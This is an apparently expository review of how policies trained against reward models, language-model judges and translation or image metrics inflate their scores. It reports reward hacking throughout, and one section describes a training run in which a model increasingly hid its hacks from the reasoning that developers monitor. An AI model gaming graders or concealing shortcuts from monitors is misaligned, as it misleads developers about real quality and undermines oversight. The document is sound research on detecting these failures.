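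A grader with high accuracy on a fixed test set makes few mistakes on those answers, but its mistakes can become more common after a policy is trained against it. Policies have learned to exploit judges that agreed closely with people on fixed answers.

Accuracy on a fixed test set shows how well a grader judges outputs like those in the test, in the same format. This is enough for a developer to reject a bad grader or to choose one for best-of-n sampling with a moderate n on a familiar model. To justify using the grader on a finished policy, the developer would need to know the grader's accuracy on that policy's own answers. Meta came closer to this than a public benchmark can, because its annotators kept judging answers from recent versions of Llama 2-Chat. But they judged those answers before each new round of training, so the policy that the reward models scored was always one round ahead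 of the answers people had checked.

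## Language models rescored after training by an outside standard

The most direct way to measure inflation is to score a policy's improvement with both its training grader and an outside standard that played no part in training, then compare the two gains. Such standards are scarce because developers mostly use graders for tasks that have no answer key. Researchers have worked around this in several ways, including using a large reward model's scores to define quality and choosing problems with known answers.

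### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues, working at OpenAI in 2022, wanted to trace how real quality changes as a policy trains. That takes more human judgements than most projects can afford, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. Whatever this "gold" model scored highly counted as good by definition. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to general instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
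2. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these comparisons, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing.
3. They optimised a policy against each small reward model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
4. They scored the results with both the small model and the gold model.

The gold score had a simple shape when they plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

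best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy scores 0. α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the decline sets in. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, without deriving them from a theory, and the second one fails very close to d = 0. However, the best-of-n formula, which they chose using values of n up to 1,000, accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

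The formulas also show where a developer should stop. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. With 60,000 samples, d is about 3.2 and the gold score has dropped to 0.66. The small models' scores grew roughly in proportion to d at large distances, so the gain measured by the training grader would grow by more than half between those two points.

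Larger reward models delayed the decline and raised the peak. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. A small reward model may therefore look as useful as a large one early in training but fail much sooner. More training data also helped, although reward models of any size learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still lists this as a gap in its review of earlier work.

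Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap between the small reward model's score and the gold score, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation.

At any given distance from the starting policy, training with a KL penalty gave a higher score on the small reward model but the same gold score, so the penalty inflated the small model's score further. Its only benefit was to stop the policy from moving further, which a developer could also do by ending the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

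"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also uses the formula to estimate the benefit of training in rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, splitting a run into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd log(k). For five rounds, the number Meta used for Llama 2-Chat, the gain is about 1.6βd. New rounds counter only the decline described by β, not the inflation from ordinary noise in the scores, which is already present early in the curve.

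Later work extended the pattern to DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the outside standard and found that the formula from reinforcement learning fitted them well. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in √KL fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in win rates is better established than the exact formula.

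Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold-model set-up captures only the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, not any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If human raters favour confident answers and the gold model learned that preference from them, the experiment counts the preference as quality. The gold model also labelled every pair without noise, whereas real raters make mistakes.

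### Policies checked against an answer key

Mathematics problems with known answers avoid this difficulty. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and withheld the answers from the judges. After brief fine-tuning on worked solutions, the policies solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems.

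Each judge was an ordinary chat model whose weights stayed fixed. It received a problem and a proposed solution and had to say whether the final answer was correct by replying "Yes" or "No". The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No". Before training, Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that 80% of correct solutions passed.

The table shows the results for the smaller policy. AUC measures the judge's skill before training as the probability that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5.

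| Judge | AUC | Held-out answers accepted, before → after | Wrong training answers accepted, before → late in training | Accuracy after 150 steps (0.33 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 45% → 91% | 0.11 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% | 0.21 |
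| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% | 0.33 |

With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. A developer who relied on the judge's verdicts would have reported a gain of 34 percentage points for a policy that had become 8 points less accurate. With the best judge, accuracy did not visibly fall, but it did not improve either, even though acceptance rose by 11 points. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points at any point in training.

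Most of the wrong answers the judges accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The largest Qwen judge scored this solution at 0.82 and accepted it.

#### Whether the judges were to blame

Flat accuracy could also mean that the training method was too weak to teach these policies anything. Wang tested this by repeating the training with the answer key as the reward and checking the results on 500 problems. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges had prevented that policy from improving. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so the judges may not be why it failed to improve. However, it still scored 0.32 on the original 200 problems after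 150 steps with the answer key as the reward, so the training method alone does not explain its fall to 0.09 or 0.02.

In a second check, the accuracy of the answers that the policies wrote during training rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, often by a lot. The policies wrote these answers by sampling words at random according to their probabilities, whereas Wang tested held-out accuracy by always taking the most probable next word. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 23 points with random sampling but by only 3.5 points with the most probable words, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The policy was mostly giving its usual answer more consistently. Even with an answer key, a developer who checks only training samples can therefore overestimate progress.

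#### Better judges and deeper exploitation

Wang measured how deeply a policy exploited its judge with

depth = (late acceptance of wrong answers − initial acceptance) / (1 − initial acceptance)

For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, the depth is (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265), or about 0.81, which means that false acceptances had risen by roughly four fifths of the most they could have. Judges with higher AUC tended to have lower depths, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 combinations (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family of models, the larger judge had the lower depth. Size was a poor guide across families, where judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had depths of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo-2).

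Wang's results suggest that how well a judge holds up depends more on its own accuracy than on its lead over the policy, although some researchers expect a large lead in capability to be enough. Wang compared a 3-billion-parameter judge, 6.3 times the size of the smaller policy, with a 7-billion-parameter judge, 4.9 times the size of the larger policy. The 3-billion-parameter judge had the bigger lead in both size and measured skill, but the policy trained against it reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. The 12 combinations were too few to separate the effects of accuracy and lead statistically.

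These results don't transfer directly to large systems. The policies were tiny, the judges answered in one word without reasoning first, and Wang used no KL penalty. Each combination had only two to four runs, and the 12 combinations share judges and policies, so they are not independent tests. Judges that reason may do better, though Wang cites 2026 work by Yixin Liu and colleagues in which policies trained with such judges earned high scores partly by producing adversarial outputs. The experiment still shows that a judge's scores can rise steadily on a task where scoring against an answer key shows no improvement.

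### A flaw added on purpose

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, but researchers can create a known error by adding one to the grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a second judge that looks for one chosen feature:

training reward = normal judge's score + 0.5 if the feature is present

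The feature was particular words, a particular format, a phrase of blessing, or the policy's praise for its own answer. The outside standard was the normal judge's score without the bonus. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with each feature on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench.

In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the training reward diverged from the normal judge's score. On the instruction-following data, this began around step 116 for particular words but only around step 478 for self-praise. In the first 60 steps, the words had appeared slightly more often in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, while self-praise had appeared less often. The researchers suggest that ordinary training strengthens a habit that is already more common in good answers, so the policy discovers the extra reward for it sooner. A short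 training run can therefore show no sign of a flaw in the grader that a longer run would expose.

On HealthBench, the starting policy scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, sometimes did not show the damage. Among the policies trained on instruction following, the one trained with the self-praise bonus scored higher on Arena-Hard than the one trained without any bonus (10.5 against 8.5), but much lower on a test of following instructions (23.7 against 33.3). Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge gave higher scores to some of the habits the policy had learned.

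Planting a flaw makes the cause of the inflation clear, but the planted flaw is larger and simpler than most natural ones. The normal judge also has its own biases, and the experiment's measure of quality includes them.

### A panel of stronger judges

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI studied natural flaws instead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that the training grader marked as met.

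The researchers ran the training twice in each field, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, used only for evaluation, then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. On answers from the starting model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields but cost much more to run.

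#### The exploitation rate

A policy can earn more reward because it improves or because the grader makes more mistakes in its favour. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at each criterion that the training grader marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. They called a new credit incorrect if all three panel judges rejected it, and defined

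exploitation rate = (weight of incorrect new credits) / (weight of all new credits)

Suppose an answer about a painkiller has five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Training grader, previous → current checkpoint | Panel judges who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a suitable drug | 5 | met → met | 3 |
| Gives the dose and the daily maximum | 4 | not met → met | 0 |
| Warns about alcohol | 3 | not met → met | 3 |
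| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | not met → met | 1 |
| Mentions kidney disease | 2 | not met → not met | 0 |

The middle three criteria are new credits, with a total weight of 10. Only the credit for the dose counts as incorrect, so the exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40%. Two of the three panel judges also reject the credit for seeing a doctor, but the rule requires all three to reject it. Under a majority rule, the rate would be 70%. The published figures are therefore conservative. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same developer as both training graders, and any leniency it shares with them lowers the rate.

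Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the rate on 300 test prompts in each field:

| Field | Weak training grader | Strong training grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

In the medical run with the weak grader, the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing, while the panel's reward improved much less and levelled off. By the end of the run, about two thirds of the policy's apparent new gains between checkpoints were not real, according to the panel. With the strong grader, the two rewards stayed close together.

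When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with the larger 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. These policies earned higher rewards from the panel, so they were better, but the grader's mistakes accounted for as much of their apparent progress as in the original experiment.

The weak grader's poor results are surprising because it did nearly as well as the other judges on fixed answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical experts on about 3,200 judgements, measuring agreement by macro-F1, which gives passes and failures equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Yet by the end of training, about 65% of the new credits from GPT-4o-mini were incorrect, compared with about 20% of those from GPT-OSS-120B.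 A developer who compared the two graders only on the fixed test might well have chosen the cheaper one, GPT-4o-mini.

The same comparison weakens the evidence against the strong grader. The grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. The experts judged answers from GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies, so nobody knows how accurate the panel was on the policies' answers.

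#### The check on HealthBench

HealthBench offers a more independent test because physicians wrote its criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues tested every second checkpoint of the medical policies on 1,000 of its conversations. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its earlier gain. The policy trained with the strong grader rose to 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

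GPT-4.1, which graded these answers, is also an OpenAI model. That overlap would be more likely to hide a decline than to create one, so it doesn't undermine the result for the weak grader. The policy still kept three quarters of its improvement on HealthBench, so training had raised real quality as well as inflating the score. Stopping at step 200 would have produced a better policy. A developer could have seen reason to stop there in the panel's scores or the self-internalization gap, which Mahmoud and colleagues calculate from the policy's own probabilities, but not in GPT-4o-mini's scores.

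#### How the graders went wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 incorrect credits. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to describe and sort them, and three kinds of mistake were about equally common:

- In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the grader passed an answer that met only some of them, such as the dose without the daily maximum.
- In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer had only implied.
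- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the specific point.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the different kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both, and those proportions barely changed during training. Better graders seem to make the same kinds of mistakes, but fewer of them. An evaluation grader that is more accurate than the training grader may therefore still be lenient in the same kinds of cases.

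### Taking away the rubric

The panel used the same rubrics as the training graders, so it could not detect faults in the rubrics. With the rubrics, the three judges favored the medical policy trained with the strong grader over the starting model, but without them they mostly preferred the starting model.

The judges without rubrics also scored five qualities from 1 to 7. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers had become almost three times as long. These changes fit what the rubrics rewarded. The share of criteria met rose from 28% to 43% for criteria that required something to be present, and fell from 52% to 50% for those that required accuracy or the absence of something. Nobody can list every way in which an answer might mislead or ramble, whereas the facts it should contain are easy to list.

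Training with a stronger grader reduced the loss in overall quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. Even in the science run with the strong grader, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues prompted the rubric-free judges to count false claims and to score a long, partly wrong list below a short, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it specifically penalizes the kind of answer that training had produced, so a more neutral prompt might have given a smaller reversal. They also checked the panel against experts on individual criteria, which is weak evidence of how well it judges whole answers. We can therefore be more confident that the two standards conflict than that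 the rubric-free judges are right.

That disagreement shows that training and evaluation overlap when they share a rubric, even if the evaluation graders come from three developers and played no part in training.

### Training that put pressure on the model's reasoning

When the training grader judges what the policy writes about its own behaviour, that behaviour can also serve as the outside standard. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, or earning a high reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on that reasoning.

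Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

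Judged by its reasoning, the model seemed to improve greatly, but its solutions showed that it took more shortcuts and hid more of them. If hacks became 26% more common, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

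Training made the model's reasoning a less reliable guide to its hacks, which developers read the reasoning to detect. The reasoning still had some value as evidence, since the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end. These results come from one small run and one comparison run, so other explanations are possible.

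## Translation and image systems checked against human ratings

Translation and image generation allow a more direct check than answer keys or panels of judges, which stand in for a system's users, because researchers in both fields have collected human ratings. They cover outputs that a grader helped select and outputs from systems that a grader helped train. Human raters usually found that using a grader improved the output, but by less than the grader's scores implied. Graders were also unreliable at ranking the best systems against each other.

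### Choosing translations with a metric

Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the candidate translation that is most similar on average to the others, on the assumption that it is unlikely to contain a serious error. Suppose the metric rates the similarity of candidates A and B at 0.8, A and C at 0.7, and B and C at 0.5. The average similarity is 0.75 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.60 for C, so the system outputs A.

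Pombal and colleagues applied this method to Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, with 20 candidates for each sentence. Two of the metrics they used for selection, COMET and BLEURT, are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. A third, chrF, counts the short strings of characters that a translation shares with a human reference. The table shows their results for English to Chinese, including scores from MetricX, a neural metric from Google that was not used for selection. Lower MetricX scores are better.

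| How the system chose its translation | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next word each time | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| Selection by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| Selection by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| Selection by chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

Each of the three metrics used to select translations scored its own selections highest. COMET and BLEURT each scored the other's selections slightly below the ordinary translations, while MetricX scored both sets above them. On the three other language pairs in the study, however, selecting with either COMET or BLEURT raised both scores.

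A developer who used COMET both to choose translations and to report the results would have claimed a gain of 1.16 points. Pombal and colleagues cite a published conversion in which a gain of more than one point normally means that people would prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. They warn that this figure is probably too high when COMET has chosen the translations. With 50 candidates instead of 20, the gain in COMET grew to 1.50 points, although the loss in chrF shrank from 3.48 to 2.88.

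Language-model judges behaved in much the same way. On Chinese to English, selecting translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised the average Prometheus rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Prometheus and a second judge, InstructScore, each scored the other's choices slightly above the ordinary translations. A developer who selected with one judge and checked with the other would have seen both judges' scores rise, while COMET and chrF would have fallen.

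Pombal and colleagues checked how often COMET and chrF agreed on individual sentences, which the averages do not show. When they compared the 7-billion-parameter Tower model with its 70-billion-parameter version, neither of which used a metric to select translations, the two metrics agreed on which translation was better for more than 70% of sentences. When they compared the smaller model with and without COMET selection, agreement fell to about 63%. For roughly a third of sentences, COMET rated the selected translation higher while chrF did not.

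### Filtering training data with a metric

Researchers can also use a metric to select a model's training data. Pombal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on 80,000 translated sentences from a pool of 10 million. They picked the sentences either at random or by taking those that scored highest on CometKiwi, MetricX or xCOMET, another neural metric. They used versions of these metrics that need no reference translation.

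Filtering with CometKiwi improved scores on all nine metrics for all four language pairs. On English to Chinese, for example, COMET rose from 76.78 to 79.28 and chrF from 24.36 to 26.57. Filtering with the other metrics also helped on most measures.

The evidence that metrics favoured their own selections was weaker here. On English to Chinese, each of the three filtering metrics gave its best score to the model trained on the data that metric had selected. On the other three language pairs, 26 of the 27 scores, including all of xCOMET's, favoured the model trained on CometKiwi's selection, probably because CometKiwi picked better training data. On German to English, MetricX rated the model trained on its own selection below the one trained on random data.

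Filtering went badly in one case, English to German with xCOMET. The xCOMET score rose from 62.34 to 64.91, but chrF fell from 50.75 to 39.61 and COMET from 69.34 to 65.46. A developer who reported only xCOMET would have claimed an improvement. No people rated the translations in the filtering experiments, so the evidence for and against each filter comes only from the metrics.

### What people thought of selected translations

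chrF can fall without translations getting worse, because a good translation can use different words from the reference. Tan and colleagues tested best-of-n selection for English-to-Japanese translation, using the metric KIWI22 to choose among as many as 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 sentences for each model size, with and without selection, on a scale from 0 to 100.

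| Model size (parameters) | Single attempt | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

People preferred the selected translations at every size, often by a wide margin. They rated the 14-billion-parameter model with selection about as highly as the 72-billion-parameter model without it. On BLEU and a variant of chrF, no smaller model with selection outscored a larger one without it, so these metrics understated the gain. With only 50 sentences per model, small differences in the table mean little, but the overall improvement is clear.

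Icelandic, a language the Qwen models handle poorly, gave the opposite result. For a sentence about prison oversight, KIWI22 scored a single garbled attempt at 0.30. The best of 1,024 attempts scored 0.80 and was fairly accurate, but it was almost entirely in Chinese. KIWI22 receives only the source sentence and the translation, not the language the user wanted.

The other neural metrics should have done better, because they also used an Icelandic reference, but their scores rose steadily as the number of candidates grew. The chrF variant fell sharply for every model except the largest. On Icelandic, the neural metrics that Tan and colleagues used for the final evaluation therefore missed the same failure as KIWI22, while the simpler chrF variant detected it, even though it had missed real gains in Japanese.

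### The Tower system at WMT24

WMT24, the 2024 round of the translation field's annual competition, had people rate the entries. One entry, a version of Tower-v2, used COMET to choose its translations. It ranked first on all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. Pombal and his co-authors reported this problem, and several of them, including Pombal, had helped build Tower.

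The organisers' automatic ranking combined MetricX and a larger version of CometKiwi. It left out COMET, the metric used to choose Tower's translations. The organisers were therefore following the usual advice to evaluate with different metrics from the one used to choose the output, but their ranking still placed Tower higher than people did.

The human ratings also suggest that COMET exaggerated Tower's advantage. For English-to-Chinese translation, Pombal and colleagues compared Tower and GPT-4, the system people rated highest, with four systems that had not used COMET. For a similar difference in human ratings, COMET tended to give Tower a larger lead than it gave GPT-4.

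They then measured how closely each metric agreed with human ratings of Tower. For every pair of systems that included Tower, they compared how strongly the metric and the human ratings favoured one system over the other. The agreement score is 1 when both favour the same system with equal confidence, and 0 when they favour opposite systems with complete certainty. A metric that never favoured either system would score at least 0.5.

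| Metric | Tower against all systems | Tower against GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |

COMET did as well as the alternatives, even though it was the metric used to choose Tower's translations. This weakens the case for switching metrics, since replacing COMET with any one of the others would have gained nothing on this test. COMET's small lead in the last column isn't a reason to prefer it, because almost all of that lead comes from one language pair, Czech to Ukrainian.

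In the comparison with the three strong rivals, the four neural metrics received identical scores on eight of the 11 language pairs. They scored a nearly perfect 0.996 on English to Czech but only 0.30 on English to Japanese, where they mostly contradicted the human ratings. When one of these metrics was wrong about Tower, the others usually were too.

Replacing COMET with chrF, a very different kind of metric, did not solve the problem either. Against the strong rivals, chrF did worse than a metric that scored everything equally would have done. Pombal and colleagues suggest that metrics based on matching text may be biased against translations that a neural metric has chosen. That would fit the English-to-Japanese ratings in Tan and colleagues' study. Pombal and colleagues propose correcting COMET's scores using several other metrics instead of relying on a single replacement.

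All the neural metrics did much worse when comparing Tower with its strong rivals than with the whole field. Most of their success came from correctly scoring Tower above clearly weaker systems. Their scores were only a little more useful than no scores for deciding which of the top systems was best.

### Three reward models for images

Image reward models score an image against its prompt and, like those behind chatbots, usually learn from human comparisons. Three are especially common in research:

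- ImageReward, from 2023, learned from about 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators, who considered how well an image matched its prompt, how realistic it looked and whether it was harmful.
- PickScore learned from more than 500,000 choices by people using an image generator. It builds on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text.
- HPSv2 also builds on CLIP and learned from 798,000 human choices.

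In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) first tested their reward model as an evaluator. It put six image generators in the same order as a human ranking, which the researchers did themselves on 100 prompts. CLIP's order had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human one, and the order from FID, a traditional measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones overall, had only 0.09. None of the six generators had been trained with ImageReward, so the test doesn't show how fairly it would grade one that had.

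#### Choosing among 64 images

A second experiment comes closer to that question. For each prompt, a reward model chose the best of 64 images from Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the generator to raise a reward model's score, then produced images without selection. People ranked the results, and ImageReward scored them. HPS in the table is the predecessor of HPSv2. The figures are for prompts from real users, and the win rates are against the original generator.

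| Method | Reward model used | Gain in ImageReward score | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | ImageReward | 1.23 | 73.3% |
| Best of 64 | PickScore | 0.60 | 72.2% |
| Best of 64 | HPS | 0.52 | 67.2% |
| Fine-tuning | ImageReward | 0.50 | 58.4% |
| Fine-tuning | PickScore | 0.36 | 56.9% |
| Fine-tuning | HPS | 0.37 | 52.9% |

ImageReward scored the improvement from its own selections at about twice that from PickScore's (106% larger), but people saw almost no difference. Their judgments gave win rates of 73.3% and 72.2%, which correspond to gaps of 1.01 and 0.95 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so the improvement was only about 6% larger. ImageReward's selections did somewhat better when Xu and colleagues counted wins against all the other methods, with 676 to PickScore's 620, but that is still far short of double.

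The idealised model of selection gives a rough estimate of the inflation. If scores are normally distributed, the ratio of the two gains (0.60/1.23, or 0.49) is the correlation between the two reward models' scores for images with the same prompt. If the reward models are also equally accurate, as the human win rates suggest, and their errors are independent, real quality accounts for 49% of the variance in ImageReward's scores, and ImageReward overstates the improvement from its own selections by a factor of about two. If they share errors, the true factor is larger.

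The same pattern appeared on a benchmark of 90 difficult prompts, where the gains were 1.22 and 0.57 and the win rates 74.4% and 72.7%. Xu and colleagues did not report PickScore's ratings of the images, so we can't tell whether PickScore favoured its own selections as strongly.

#### Training on the reward model

Fine-tuning on ImageReward also improved the images, but the ImageReward score was a poor guide to the size of the improvement. Selecting images by PickScore raised the ImageReward score by 0.60, and fine-tuning on ImageReward raised it by a similar 0.50. People preferred the images selected by PickScore to the original generator's 72% of the time, but preferred the fine-tuned generator's images only 58% of the time.

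Small differences in score did not reliably predict which model people preferred. On real prompts, ImageReward scored the generator fine-tuned on HPS just above the one fine-tuned on PickScore, but people preferred the PickScore version. A reward model also does not always give its highest score to the generator it was used to train. On the 90 difficult prompts, ImageReward scored the PickScore version slightly above the ImageReward version, but people preferred the ImageReward version.

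In a method called RAFT, the generator produces ten images for each prompt, ImageReward ranks them, and the generator trains on the best. After one round, people preferred the trained generator's images to the original's 50% of the time. That fell to 31% after two rounds and 21% after three. Over-optimisation is a likely explanation, but training a generator repeatedly on its own images could also have damaged it, even if the grader was good.

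#### What a score for one image misses

In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an image generator on PickScore and prompted it for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn. The images scored high but had lost the original model's variety of poses and backgrounds, which no score for a single image can measure.

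Jena and colleagues prove that this loss of variety follows from the training objective. Without a penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward produces only the top-scoring image for each prompt. This would happen even with a perfect grader, so the loss of variety does not necessarily mean that PickScore makes errors. People who compare one image with another, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, would not notice it either.

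A KL penalty can preserve variety, but its weight has to be tuned separately for each generator. With PickScore as the reward, a weight of 10 worked well for the larger of two Stable Diffusion models, but the smaller one broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Jena and colleagues instead used the original model to guide the early steps of generation, which settle the overall composition, and the fine-tuned model to guide the later steps, which add detail. In their user study, this produced better and more varied images than fine-tuning alone.

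### Biases that image reward models may share

In the ImageReward comparison, people liked the selections of different reward models about equally. A harder case is when several reward models give high scores to the same mistake. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) looked for this in inpainting, where a model fills in a missing part of an image. For each image, they used a reward model to pick the best and worst of 16 attempts, then trained the inpainting model on those pairs with DPO. They repeated this with nine public reward models and two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill.

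GPT-4, which served as the outside standard, agreed with volunteers on 86% of 500 pairs, only modestly more than HPSv2 at 82%. PickScore agreed on 80% and ImageReward on 77%. Nobody tested GPT-4's accuracy separately on the trained models' images.

The table gives some of the results for BrushNet. HPSv3 is a newer reward model, and the last row combines the rankings of all nine.

| Reward model that labelled the training pairs | HPSv2 score | PickScore score | HPSv3 score | GPT-4 rating |
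|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.51 | 22.13 | 5.75 | 79.4 |
| HPSv2 | 27.82 | 22.14 | 5.98 | 79.9 |
| PickScore | 27.32 | 22.25 | 5.75 | 82.7 |
| All nine combined | 27.80 | 22.23 | 6.07 | 82.2 |

HPSv2 scored the PickScore-trained model below the untrained one, although GPT-4 rated it the best of the four models. HPSv3 scored the PickScore-trained model about the same as the untrained one, and the HPSv2-trained model clearly higher. A developer who trained on HPSv2 and used HPSv3 as a check would have seen both scores rise, while GPT-4's rating rose by only half a point out of 100.

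The disagreement grew as Shen and colleagues trained for longer, adding more data labelled by HPSv2. Scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and a model of aesthetic taste improved, but GPT-4's ratings fell markedly in the later stages. The researchers suspect that the public reward models share biases in brightness, composition and colour.

Their evidence for those particular biases comes from looking at examples, not from measurements. Models trained on HPSv2 tended to produce bright, detailed images with vivid colours, while those trained on PickScore produced dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. This fits the different results for the two inpainting models. BrushNet's images were already vivid, so training on HPSv2 made them garish. FLUX.1 Fill's images started out plainer, and GPT-4 gave the HPSv2-trained version the highest rating on both benchmarks.

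*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeated selection with PickScore produced over-saturated images, the reverse of its effect on inpainting. A reward model's bias may depend on which images it has to choose from, so a developer who knows how it affected one generator can't assume it will affect another in the same way.

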